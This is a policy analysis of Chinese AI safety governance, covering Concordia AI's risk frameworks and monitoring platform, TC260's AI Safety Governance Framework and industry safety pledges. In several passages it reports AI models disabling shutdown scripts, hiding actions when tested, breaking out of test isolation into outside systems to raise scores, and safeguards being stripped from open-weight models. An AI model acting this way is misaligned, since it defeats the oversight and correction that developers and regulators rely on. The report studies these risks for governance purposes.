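Each area has two kinds of threshold. A *red line* marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a *yellow line* gives early warning that a model is approaching it. These thresholds are the framework's central device, and they came from Concordia's state-backed partner, the Shanghai laboratory. Its researchers proposed both lines in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), before Concordia worked on the project, and presented the yellow line as an extension of the "responsible scaling policies" of the American company Anthropic. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while those above it would need stricter safety measures.

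Developers judge how close a model is to a red line by considering the setting in which people will use it, who might cause harm with it, and what it can do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth consideration, how well society can withstand the harm. Suppose that a model can find and exploit flaws in common business software. Few attackers will get much use out of it if the developer offers it only to customers whose identity it has checked and cuts off those who abuse it, but many more will if anyone can run it unsupervised. If software companies repair flaws within hours, society can tolerate a model that would be too dangerous if repairs took months.

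The developer then puts the model in one of three zones. The middle column below gives the general response, and the right-hand column Tse and colleagues' version for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Zone | General response | Response for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continued monitoring | Full release, with documentation and monitoring through whatever feedback is available |
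| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Staged release, access for vetted users, or hosting on the developer's servers while it considers releasing the weights |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both | Suspend release; if the danger appears only afterwards, the wider ecosystem has to respond |

The researchers tested more than 20 models for the first version. All of them fell in the green or yellow zones, and none crossed a red line. In a later round, they found that a model became dishonest on other subjects too when as little as 1 to 5 percent of its training data was false. This result is more worrying than the zone ratings because a developer could introduce that much false data by accident.

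The framework's main weakness is that it leaves so much judgement to the developer. Tse and colleagues recommend weighing the four considerations together instead of setting a separate test for each. This is sensible, since a dangerous ability matters more in some settings than in others, but two companies could choose different zones based on the same results. The company that wants to release the model also makes the decision, and nobody outside it can enforce a red line.

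### Rewriting the rules for open models

Many of China's best models are open-weight, which creates a problem for the original framework. Its safeguards for the yellow zone include identity checks on users, filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and control over where customers deploy the model. A developer loses all of these when it publishes the weights, and it cannot reverse the release.

In November 2026 Concordia published a companion framework for open models, by Tse and colleagues. Three of its eight authors work for Z.AI, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua research and develops the GLM models. The framework recommends that developers of open models plan for the worst case by assuming that somebody capable will remove a model's refusals, and that they measure what the model can do without them. A closed model's developer can instead test the system as customers will use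 it, with its refusals and monitoring in place. The framework also recommends setting lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones.

A single skilled team can remove a model's safety training and republish the result for ordinary users who could never have done it themselves. This takes little effort with present methods. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored dangerous knowledge that a model had supposedly "unlearned". They see more promise in filtering hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, although a user can still supply the missing information later.

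They also ask developers to measure *marginal risk*, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing tools. A model that only matches cheap, widely available tools adds little risk. This reasoning is reasonable for any one release, but many small increases in danger can add up to a large one, so Tse and colleagues also ask companies to review the cumulative trend.

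The companion is less convincing on loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. But in discussing accidents, they argue that the host of a closed model can correct a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open model depends on others to install the correction. The same difference would seem to apply to a model that people could no longer control. It may be relevant that a company with a large interest in open release helped to write the text, though foreign researchers also disagree about this question.

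### Measuring risk across models

Concordia's second technical project, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, is more clearly its own work. It compares models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia presented the first results, for the third quarter of 2025, in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. It created the platform because developers' own assessments follow no common standard and occasional outside tests do not show a trend.

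Each model gets two scores in each area, both from existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The *capability score* measures how much the model could contribute to harm. In cyber offence, for example, the tests cover knowledge of attacks, exploitation of software flaws and "capture the flag" hacking exercises. The *safety score* measures how well the model refuses dangerous requests, withstands attempts to trick it, or tells the truth. Concordia combines the two into a *risk index*, which goes up with capability and down with safety.

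Concordia's summary does not give the formula, but a simplified one of the same kind can illustrate it. This formula multiplies a model's capability score by the fraction by which its safety score falls short of 100. A model that scores 60 out of 100 for capability and 80 for safety gets 60 × 0.20 = 12. If its successor scores 80 for capability and is no safer, its index is 80 × 0.20 = 16, a third higher. The developer would have to raise the safety score to 85 to bring the index back to 12.

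In 2025, Concordia found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were much more capable than other models but only about as safe. As a result, most of the models with the worst combinations of capability and safety scores were reasoning models.

The headline figures in Concordia's first release were one-year increases in the *cumulative maximum*, the highest index that any model had reached so far. It rose by 31 percent in cyber offence, 38 percent in biological risks, 17 percent in chemical risks and 50 percent in loss of control. The cumulative maximum can never fall, even if every later model scores lower. It is a fair way to track the most dangerous model available, particularly when people can keep downloaded weights forever, but it is a poor measure of whether typical models are getting safer. The indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax,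 for example, first rose and then fell in three of the four areas.

The results also depended heavily on the choice of benchmark. Concordia used two sets of harmful biology questions. On one, 40 percent of models refused more than four-fifths of the requests, but on the other only 15 percent did. The evidence on loss of control was more indirect. Concordia treated dishonesty as an early-warning sign, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions, and found that 30 percent of models scored below 50 out of 100 for honesty. Honesty in a test is related to staying under human control, but a model could do well on such a test and still resist correction in other circumstances. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the latest models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

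Later findings were more mixed. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that, in the first quarter of that year, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This is plausible, because it is easier to teach a model to refuse a known kind of request than to make it trustworthy in situations that nobody has anticipated. Version 2.0 of the platform followed at WAIC on 19 July, and in August Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

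A severalfold rise is much larger than the 17 to 50 percent reported in the first release. Models had become much more capable in the meantime, which could raise the indices even as safeguards against misuse improved. But a new version of a platform can also bring new tests or a new scale, so it would be unwise to compare the August figures directly with those of 2025.

The platform is the best evidence on the fourth test of independence, whether an organisation can publish unwelcome findings. In the 2025 results, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families had consistently low risk indices, and only they stayed above 80 out of 100 throughout the tests of resistance to 31 jailbreak methods (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training). Concordia singled out Tencent, one of China's most powerful technology companies, for a steep rise in the biological risk of its Hunyuan models.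 A Beijing organisation that wanted only to please would not have published a ranking with two American companies at the top.

Still, Concordia criticised only companies, which Chinese regulators also often fault for weak safeguards. None of the four areas covers censorship, surveillance or military use, and Concordia has not taken the harder step of calling a ministry's policy dangerous.

### Reports, forums and visits abroad

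Tse divides Concordia's work into standards and policy in China, cooperation with AI companies, and international dialogue. The international work is the easiest to verify because other people were present.

Concordia's best-known publication is *State of AI Safety in China*, an English-language survey first published in October 2023. Tse handed it to other participants at the Bletchley summit. By the spring 2024 edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia had briefed more than a dozen organisations on the survey, including the Brookings Institution, Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute. The 2026 edition came out that July with an interactive website.

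Many foreigners rely on Concordia as an intermediary because of these surveys. This brings a risk of bias, since an organisation that needs good relations in Beijing has reason to describe Chinese policy favourably. Tse is also an advocate, and wrote an article for *Time* titled "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." The 2024 survey was reasonably candid, though. It reported that Chinese industry associations worked mainly on content and data security and much less on frontier safety, and Concordia published its database of research papers so that others could check the count.

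Concordia AI runs a safety forum in Shanghai during WAIC. It says the speakers in July 2026 included Yoshua Bengio, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai laboratory, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy on technology. The forum brings Chinese policy advisers together with foreign scientists, but it depends on a state-backed conference that could decline to host it the following year.

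Concordia also has standing among foreign researchers. Tse serves with Bengio, Xue and Andrew Yao on the steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international agreement on research priorities. Tse also co-authored *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a paper led by researchers at Oxford.

In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff on China's approach to AI safety. The trip also included visits to technology companies in New York and Washington, an invitation-only conference in Berkeley and events around the UN General Assembly, according to a Politico report summarised in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026). Ng said the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing the development of advanced AI if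 the United States agreed to do the same. Concordia can report what Chinese scientists and companies think, but it cannot speak for the government.

Google DeepMind has also taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted. These contacts were unusual at a time when, as Maxwell noted, the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. A ministry's own institute would probably have had more trouble gaining access to OpenAI.

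### Who has used its work

The record of Concordia's work inside China consists largely of Tse's own statements. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Concordia takes part in national committees that set AI standards, gives expert advice to government bodies, and helps leading laboratories and companies develop safety frameworks. These claims are believable because few of the experts the CAC consults know foreign practice as well as Concordia does. But taking part in a committee shows only that Concordia had the chance to be heard, and in describing this work Tse did not identify a rule or passage that came from it.

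Similar wording in official documents doesn't prove that Concordia influenced them. TC260's first risk framework already listed loss of human control in September 2024, ten months before Concordia and the Shanghai laboratory published theirs. Official documents may also influence Concordia's work. Tse and colleagues cite TC260's advice on open-source models in support of their own proposals, which is a sensible choice for a group that wants officials to find its work acceptable.

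The evidence of Concordia's influence is better for developers, at least for two of them. The Shanghai laboratory co-wrote the main framework and used it to test models. But the laboratory is state-backed and already had its own ideas about red and yellow lines, so it is difficult to separate Concordia's contribution from what the laboratory would have done alone.

When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in 2026, it cited dual-use risks and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then broadened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This sequence is almost exactly what the companion framework recommends for the yellow zone.

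Tse and colleagues use the staged release as an example of good practice. But it was under way by early September, and the framework came out in November, so it is unclear whether Concordia influenced the release. Z.AI may have acted on private advice from Concordia, or it may have had its own reasons and Concordia then turned the company's practice into general guidance. Even in the second case, the guidance would be of some use, since other developers could copy a procedure that a Chinese competitor had tried. Z.AI's three co-authors show that the company took the work seriously, but the text does not commit it to treat its next model the same way.

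Other companies also became more careful that autumn. In October Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot had restricted its Kimi model's help with cyberattacks. It is hard to credit Concordia with either change, because China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and biological risks in September, and such a warning is a strong enough reason for a Chinese company to act.

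### More papers, little independent money

Research on frontier AI safety in China has grown quickly. Concordia counted an average of 6 papers a month in the middle of 2023 and nearly 15 a month in the six months before its spring 2024 survey. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites later figures of around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, from Concordia's July 2026 edition.

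Concordia produced the 2024 figures by collecting papers and preprints with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. It included only research on frontier models, mainly large general-purpose ones and models for scientific work, which left out many safety papers on smaller systems. The increase from 36 to 57 is 58 percent, but it compares two single months, and the number of papers in any month depends partly on conference deadlines. The count also doesn't show whether safety takes up a larger share of Chinese AI research or has only grown with the field.

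Concordia also identifies "key" research groups. In 2024 a group qualified if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, who usually direct the work, on at least three such papers. Eleven groups qualified. The July 2026 report lists 28, 20 of them at universities, and the Shanghai laboratory alone co-wrote about one paper in ten. Most of the growth has therefore been at institutions that the state funds or supervises.

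There is little sign of similar growth outside them. Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026 that independent safety researchers have "basically no money", which he blames on a lack of philanthropy and of established full-time jobs. This is an informed impression, as there are no figures for how much independent groups receive.

China has plenty of charitable money. The survey *Giving China 2024*, cited by EconoTimes, estimated donations at 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research. One percent of the research money, 146 million yuan, would pay for several small safety groups. But companies gave more than three-quarters of all donations, so a safety group looking for Chinese donors would soon be talking to large companies, some of which build AI models or invest in them. The Charity Law, as amended in 2023, also states that charitable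 work upholds the party's leadership, which may discourage donors from supporting anyone who could embarrass the authorities.

Foreign foundations can't easily make up the difference. Because of the Overseas NGO Law, a new independent group would usually need a university or another approved institution to handle the money.

American groups work under very different conditions. Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). An independent Chinese group investigating a comparable accident at Alibaba or DeepSeek would need a funder, the company's cooperation and probably the regulator's permission.

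### Whether others could copy it

Much of Concordia's technical work would be fairly easy to reproduce. The platform relies on existing benchmarks, and anyone can read the open-weight framework. A competent team with enough money for computing could build a second risk index, which would be valuable because researchers could check the two against each other.

Chinese researchers within the state system have built comparable tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026) lists five affiliations: Zeng Yi's Beijing institute, a Beijing key laboratory, two bodies of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a group called Long-term AI. Every author from Long-term AI also belongs to at least one of the other four. These researchers may well share the views of Concordia's staff on catastrophic risk, and some of them have better access to computing and officials, but the state supervises their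 employers.

Concordia's relationships would be harder to copy. Tse had worked with OpenAI, British researchers and BAAI before most governments took an interest in AI safety, and could present Concordia to each side as a guide to the other. A newcomer would need to earn the trust of American laboratories, which have become warier of Chinese visitors, and of Chinese officials, who are now more used to handling the subject themselves. It would probably also want a state-backed partner, as Concordia has in the Shanghai laboratory. Tse remarked that technology and policy circles are closely intertwined in Chinese cities, which favours people already in them.

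A new organisation that registered as a company would not need to find a supervising unit, but it would depend on income from customers. The customers most likely to pay for safety work are the developers whose models need testing. The company could do useful private work for them, but it would find it much harder to publish a ranking that put a major customer last.

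## Standards experts and the AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a list of AI risks and recommended countermeasures that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has published every September since 2024. It has no legal force, but it has led to standards and rules. Readers can compare the yearly revisions to see which concerns grew and when, and to test whether experts influence what the state writes. Attention to extreme risks clearly grew, but it is harder to say how much of that growth was due to experts.

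### Who drafts it

TC260 formally belongs to China's national standards administration, but the CAC guides its work on the Framework and has its own subordinate bodies organise the drafting. In 2025 the organiser was CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, according to the CAC statement reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technical support centre as the organisers for version 3.0.

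These bodies then bring in other organisations. Sheehan and Singer describe the acknowledgements in version 2.0 as a list of the most influential technical organisations close to government, together with leading laboratories, universities and companies. The only non-state participants they name are two companies, Alibaba and Huawei. TC260 credits "professional institutions, research institutes and industry companies" in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Neither description mentions a non-state safety body.

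Version 1.0 mentions civil organisations as part of its audience. They were among the groups in which TC260 hoped to promote consensus, according to the English text of *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article for the official *Science and Technology Daily*, describes the government as the drafter of version 2.0 and the institutions as its collaborators. That description is probably accurate, and being named in the acknowledgements proves only that an organisation took part.

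Organisations that want to influence TC260's standards can apply to join a working group or answer a call for help with a particular standard. Until recently, a special group on emerging technologies, which also covered quantum computing, handled most of the AI safety work. In March 2026 TC260 announced a dedicated AI safety working group, WG9. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, as chair, and four vice-chairs from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the police ministry and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. All five work for state or state-backed institutions. The Shanghai laboratory and CAICT also belong to CnAISDA, but their experts probably have more influence on domestic rules through TC260, which actually writes standards.

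WG9 has at least one member from outside the state. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter from spring 2026, reports that the group had admitted Concordia. This is firmer evidence of access than Brian Tse's general remarks about sitting on standards committees, although both come from Concordia. Concordia had written its own risk framework with the Shanghai laboratory, whose director chairs the group, and this probably helped it gain admission. As a member, Concordia can expect to see and discuss drafts, but no published evidence connects it to a particular passage of the Framework.

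### What changed in three years

The table compares the versions on four subjects.

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future possibility | A sudden "leap" in intelligence could come first; prevention becomes a governing principle | Reports of models resisting shutdown and deceiving testers; a warning about self-acceleration |
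| Open-weight models | No substantial discussion | Flaws spread to later products; criminals can train "malicious models" | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
| Risk grading | The general idea of grading AI systems | Five levels and three factors | The same three factors, with an appendix on grading |
| AI agents | No separate category | No separate category | A separate category and a nine-page risk management framework |

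TC260's treatment of loss of control has moved from speculation to reported behaviour. In 2024 it wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with people for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces how the wording developed from there. In 2025 TC260 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and the principle of "preventing loss of control". It also recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

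By 2026, TC260 was describing much of this as already happening. In the preface to version 3.0, it writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn, optimise and repeatedly improve themselves, and that people may not be able to foresee or control the technology's speed and direction. In a box on unexpected behaviour, it describes models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, models that recognised a test and hid what they had done, and models that broke out of isolation to get better test scores and entered real systems outside. TC260 attributes these cases only to "industry reports".

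The framework's treatment of weapons misuse had changed most a year earlier, in version 2.0. Version 1.0 included the risk that AI might help malicious actors learn about nuclear or biochemical weapons. In version 2.0, TC260 added missiles, warned that terrorists could use systems that retrieve and combine outside information, and recommended keeping sensitive material out of training data. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training data inevitably contains dual-use knowledge. In the principles of version 3.0, TC260 calls for research into shared norms for "catastrophic risks" without singling out weapons. Officials were still interested in the subject, since Concordia AI reported four days before the release that the regulator had drawn attention to the combination of AI and biology.

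Sheehan and Singer regard version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, but they found its remedy, better assessment of how flaws spread, unsatisfying. In version 3.0, TC260 explains more precisely why open release is hard to control. State television said in an interview reposted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the text also sets out prohibited acts for people who download and use such models. In the same paragraph, TC260 criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit them. The criticism is fair, and it also suits China because Chinese companies publish so many of their best models.

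Risk grading is the most practical of the additions. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. A regulator grades an AI system by where people use it, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. Suppose a hospital uses a model to tell visitors when they may come. If the hospital lets it order medicines, the setting becomes more sensitive, and if a thousand hospitals do the same, the system is also more widely used. Both changes should raise the system's grade and lead to stricter safeguards.

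The scheme leaves the details to the regulators of each sector, and Sheehan and Singer call it "a bit bureaucratic". It can also underrate extreme risks. Two of the three factors concern how people use a system, so a very capable model that a developer still uses only in its own laboratory could score low on both. Concordia's framework instead starts from dangerous abilities and asks developers to set thresholds for them.

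The section on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, divides their risks into four groups. Someone may steal an agent's credentials, or the agent may have too many permissions. The agent may misunderstand its goal, or an attacker may replace the goal with another. A tool it calls may return poisoned data. Its memory may store false or sensitive information, which affects later tasks. These are mostly ordinary security problems, but TC260 also warns that an agent may decide by itself to carry out a cyberattack to complete a legitimate task.

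In version 3.0, TC260 names "social supervision" alongside state oversight and industry self-discipline. The term could cover journalists, researchers and members of the public who report harm, but it is a stock phrase in Chinese policy, and official coverage did little to explain it. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) sets out tasks for ministries, companies and industry associations, but mentions social supervision without giving an example. Version 2.0 was somewhat more concrete because it called for complaint channels. Neither version gives outside groups a right to information about a model, which they would need to supervise its developer.

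The Framework also includes matters that have little to do with accidents or misuse. In version 3.0, TC260 calls innovation its "first priority" and lists other countries' export controls as a risk to the AI supply chain. The term *anquan* is broad enough to cover such matters.

### From framework to standard

TC260's draft standards plan of January 2025 was the first step towards turning the Framework into technical standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* found that the standards plans of that period included frontier risks, so the subject already appeared outside the Framework.

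The first standards from the plan to take effect, however, were the binding ones on labelling AI-generated content. The CAC was already working to control what circulates online and trace where it came from, and labels help with both. This probably helps explain why the labelling standards moved fastest.

Work on risk grading moved more slowly. Ten days after the release of version 2.0, TC260 called for organisations to help draft a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications. This was still one of its priorities in April 2026, more than six months later. The other priorities were the maturity of organisations' safety capabilities, human-like services, agents, guardrails and data protection. None explicitly covers weapons, and loss of control could be covered only by the work on agents and guardrails.

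TC260's own research gives a similar impression. Its 90-page report on agents, published in spring 2026, identified 11 threats and proposed eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. Most of the report concerns data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also recommends limits on what an agent may do by itself and ways for people to intervene, which would also help against loss of control. In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on agents, in which they asked developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and left the final decision with the user.

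The Framework can also affect companies before any standard exists. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a benchmark that regulators may use when they oversee products. China has no general AI law that sets out companies' duties in one place, so a cautious company may use the Framework to anticipate what officials will ask.

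Testing is the weakest part of the framework so far. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the drafting bodies, described to state media a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technical centre admitted that China still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. The workload would be considerable, since China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to figures cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). State-affiliated testers such as CAICT will presumably do most of the third-party work, but there is some room for a private organisation with the necessary skills.

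### Persuasion, borrowing or events

Chinese scientists publicly urged attention to extreme risks before TC260 wrote about them. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) series issued a statement calling for red lines against AI systems that copy themselves or seek power. Both risks appeared in version 1.0 of the framework six months later.

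Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua and other scientists met in London in April 2026 and warned that groups with limited technical skills might have some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). In September, TC260 put automated, large-scale cyberattacks near the top of the framework's preface.

This evidence rests only on timing, and no drafter has said publicly who argued for which passage. Chinese experts also disagreed with each other. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely in the near term. Officials who wanted a reason to leave extreme risks out of version 3.0 could have cited that report.

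Foreign influence explains some of the vocabulary. Self-replication and power-seeking were already familiar ideas in Western writing on AI risk when version 1.0 appeared. An expert quoted by China Daily (2025) said version 2.0 aligned further with international norms, and gave "trustworthy AI" and "AI for good" as examples. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) shows that "AI for good" was already in the 2024 text. But the drafters borrowed selectively. Anthropic advocates placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which China has not proposed, and the complaint about export controls did not come from an American document.

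The scientists most worried about catastrophe were often the ones who met foreign colleagues, which makes their persuasion of officials hard to separate from drafters' direct borrowing. A foreign idea may have entered the Framework because Yao or someone like him explained it to an official, or because a drafter had read it in translation, and the text would look the same either way.

Events explain version 3.0 better than they explain the earlier versions. OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. Officials warned about its security in February, and CNCERT issued another warning in March. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users, which drew more than a million views on one social network. TC260 drafted a guide to using OpenClaw safely, added agents to its list of priorities, and then gave them their own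 category in the Framework. Wen likewise attributes the new emphasis on agents to the leap in their abilities since late 2025.

The box on unexpected behaviour in version 3.0 supports the same conclusion. It describes models that entered outside systems to improve their test scores, which closely matches the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. A month later Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, got round the test environment of Britain's AI safety institute, which made it hard for officials in Beijing to treat the problem as an American one.

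Incidents can't explain why TC260 first wrote about loss of control in 2024, however, because nothing comparable had happened by then. Persuasion and borrowing better explain that passage. Before OpenClaw, China was also already drafting a national standard on agent security, and TC260's 90-page report had sorted agents' risks under perception, planning, memory and action. Version 3.0 also uses planning, memory and tool use as categories, which suggests that its drafters reused the committee's own work. Events seem to have determined when the subject became urgent, and officials could then draw on earlier expert work.

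The leadership also had some influence on the wording. TC260's call in version 3.0 for "technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response" repeats the readout of the Politburo's April 2025 session almost word for word. But TC260 described loss of control in 2024, and Xi's first known specific reference to it came in July 2026. This is modest evidence that an idea can reach the leadership from technical experts.

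Diplomacy may also have played a part, because the third version came out shortly before a planned meeting between Xi and Donald Trump and includes a full English text. But Sheehan and Singer argue convincingly that the 2025 version was mainly for readers in China. The CAC released it during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, although the UN General Assembly was to meet a week later. The first version had also already led to domestic standards. The third version, too, came out at Cybersecurity Week, and most of its advice is for Chinese developers, operators and users.

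### Which experts count

Sheehan and Singer see the Framework as the product of a coalition of regulators, academics and companies whose ideas feed into standards and perhaps later into regulation. Geopolitechs, writing about the same version, gives expert debate much less weight. It says academics and well-known commentators argue intensely about AI governance, but much of this "seem[s] to have limited influence on actual policymaking". It also says the CAC has avoided new binding laws and keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates.

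The disagreement is smaller than it looks because Sheehan and Singer describe people whom the CAC's bodies invited to help with the text, while Geopolitechs describes a public debate largely outside the drafting process. Geopolitechs itself reports that TC260 gathered views from across the AI community for version 1.0. An engineer at CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory may therefore shape a passage about agents even if a professor's newspaper article on the same subject has no effect.

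Later events partly support each of these views. As Sheehan and Singer expected, the Framework has led to standards on labelling and to work on grading and agents. But the subjects on which scientists such as Yao have been most outspoken still appear mainly in the Framework itself, which is not binding. The CAC seems more willing to let experts add a catastrophic risk to a list than to let them set a limit that would stop a Chinese company from releasing a model.

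A seat in WG9 is therefore more valuable to a non-state body than another public report, provided that members can do more than comment on a finished draft. Signs of influence could appear in TC260's next standards plan. The January 2025 plan was still current in April 2026, and Concordia expected revising it to be one of WG9's first tasks. A new plan that included tests for dangerous biological knowledge or resistance to shutdown would give the experts a way to influence company practice that the Framework alone does not provide.

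## Company pledges and model tests run by state-affiliated bodies

Most of China's leading developers have promised to control extreme risks before any standard requires it. Britain and South Korea arranged the first such pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. That December AIIA, the industry alliance that MIIT guides, issued a domestic version. CAICT, which in practice leads AIIA, asks companies how they are keeping their promises and also tests their models. Most Chinese companies therefore encountered the idea of a safety pledge through state-affiliated bodies. The domestic version leaves out the most demanding part of the Seoul pledge, a promise to stop work on any model that the company cannot make safe.

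### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. In its framework, a company sets its own thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, with advice from "trusted actors" such as its home government. It also explains how it chose the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If it cannot bring the risk back below the threshold, it must not develop or deploy the model. The full text is in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

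Only one Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.AI), signed at the summit. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached others beforehand, and doubts that those companies were absent simply because they lacked interest. MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had still not signed as of November 2025, according to *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks.

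Singer hoped that the domestic pledge would lead more companies to sign the Seoul one. Chinese institutions often launch their own initiative before joining a similar foreign one, because an idea with Chinese roots has more lasting legitimacy at home. In October 2023, the government announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley declaration. MiniMax and 01.AI also signed the domestic pledge before the Seoul one. But Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose models matter more, signed only the domestic pledge.

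### What the Chinese version leaves out

Seventeen companies signed AIIA's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024. They included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.AI, two state-owned telecoms groups and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. Moonshot was not on the first list. The table compares the Seoul terms with the English text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

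| | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, explain them and give examples | Set "realistic" risk baselines, with no duty to explain them |
| Testing | Assess risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training; use internal and external red-teaming for severe threats | Red-team before each release or update; test general abilities and performance in fields such as medicine, finance and law |
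| Disclosure | Publish a safety framework and report on its use; share more detail with governments; explain what part outsiders play | Disclose safety measures, and the model's abilities, limits and risks |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the thresholds | No equivalent |

Suppose a company finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and that users can easily bypass its refusals. If the company follows the Seoul terms, it will already have published a threshold for this danger and must withhold the model until it has a remedy. The AIIA terms would allow it to release the model as long as it had a safety team, carried out red-teaming, had a process for reducing risks and published some information about them.

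AIIA's text is stricter than the Seoul text on some ordinary security problems. Signatories promise to detect poisoned training data, run regular penetration tests on their infrastructure and take "appropriate" precautions when they release open-source models. The Seoul text has no separate clause on open release, an odd omission because a model is hard to withdraw once people have downloaded it.

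The domestic pledge clearly drew on the Seoul one. Singer points to similar promises and sometimes identical language, and both texts include a promise to use AI against society's greatest problems. The follow-up provides better evidence. Concordia AI reported that when CAICT encouraged signatories to share their methods for evaluating risk, it referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks. Here a foreign idea entered Chinese practice by direct borrowing, and there is no record that Chinese scientists had to persuade anyone.

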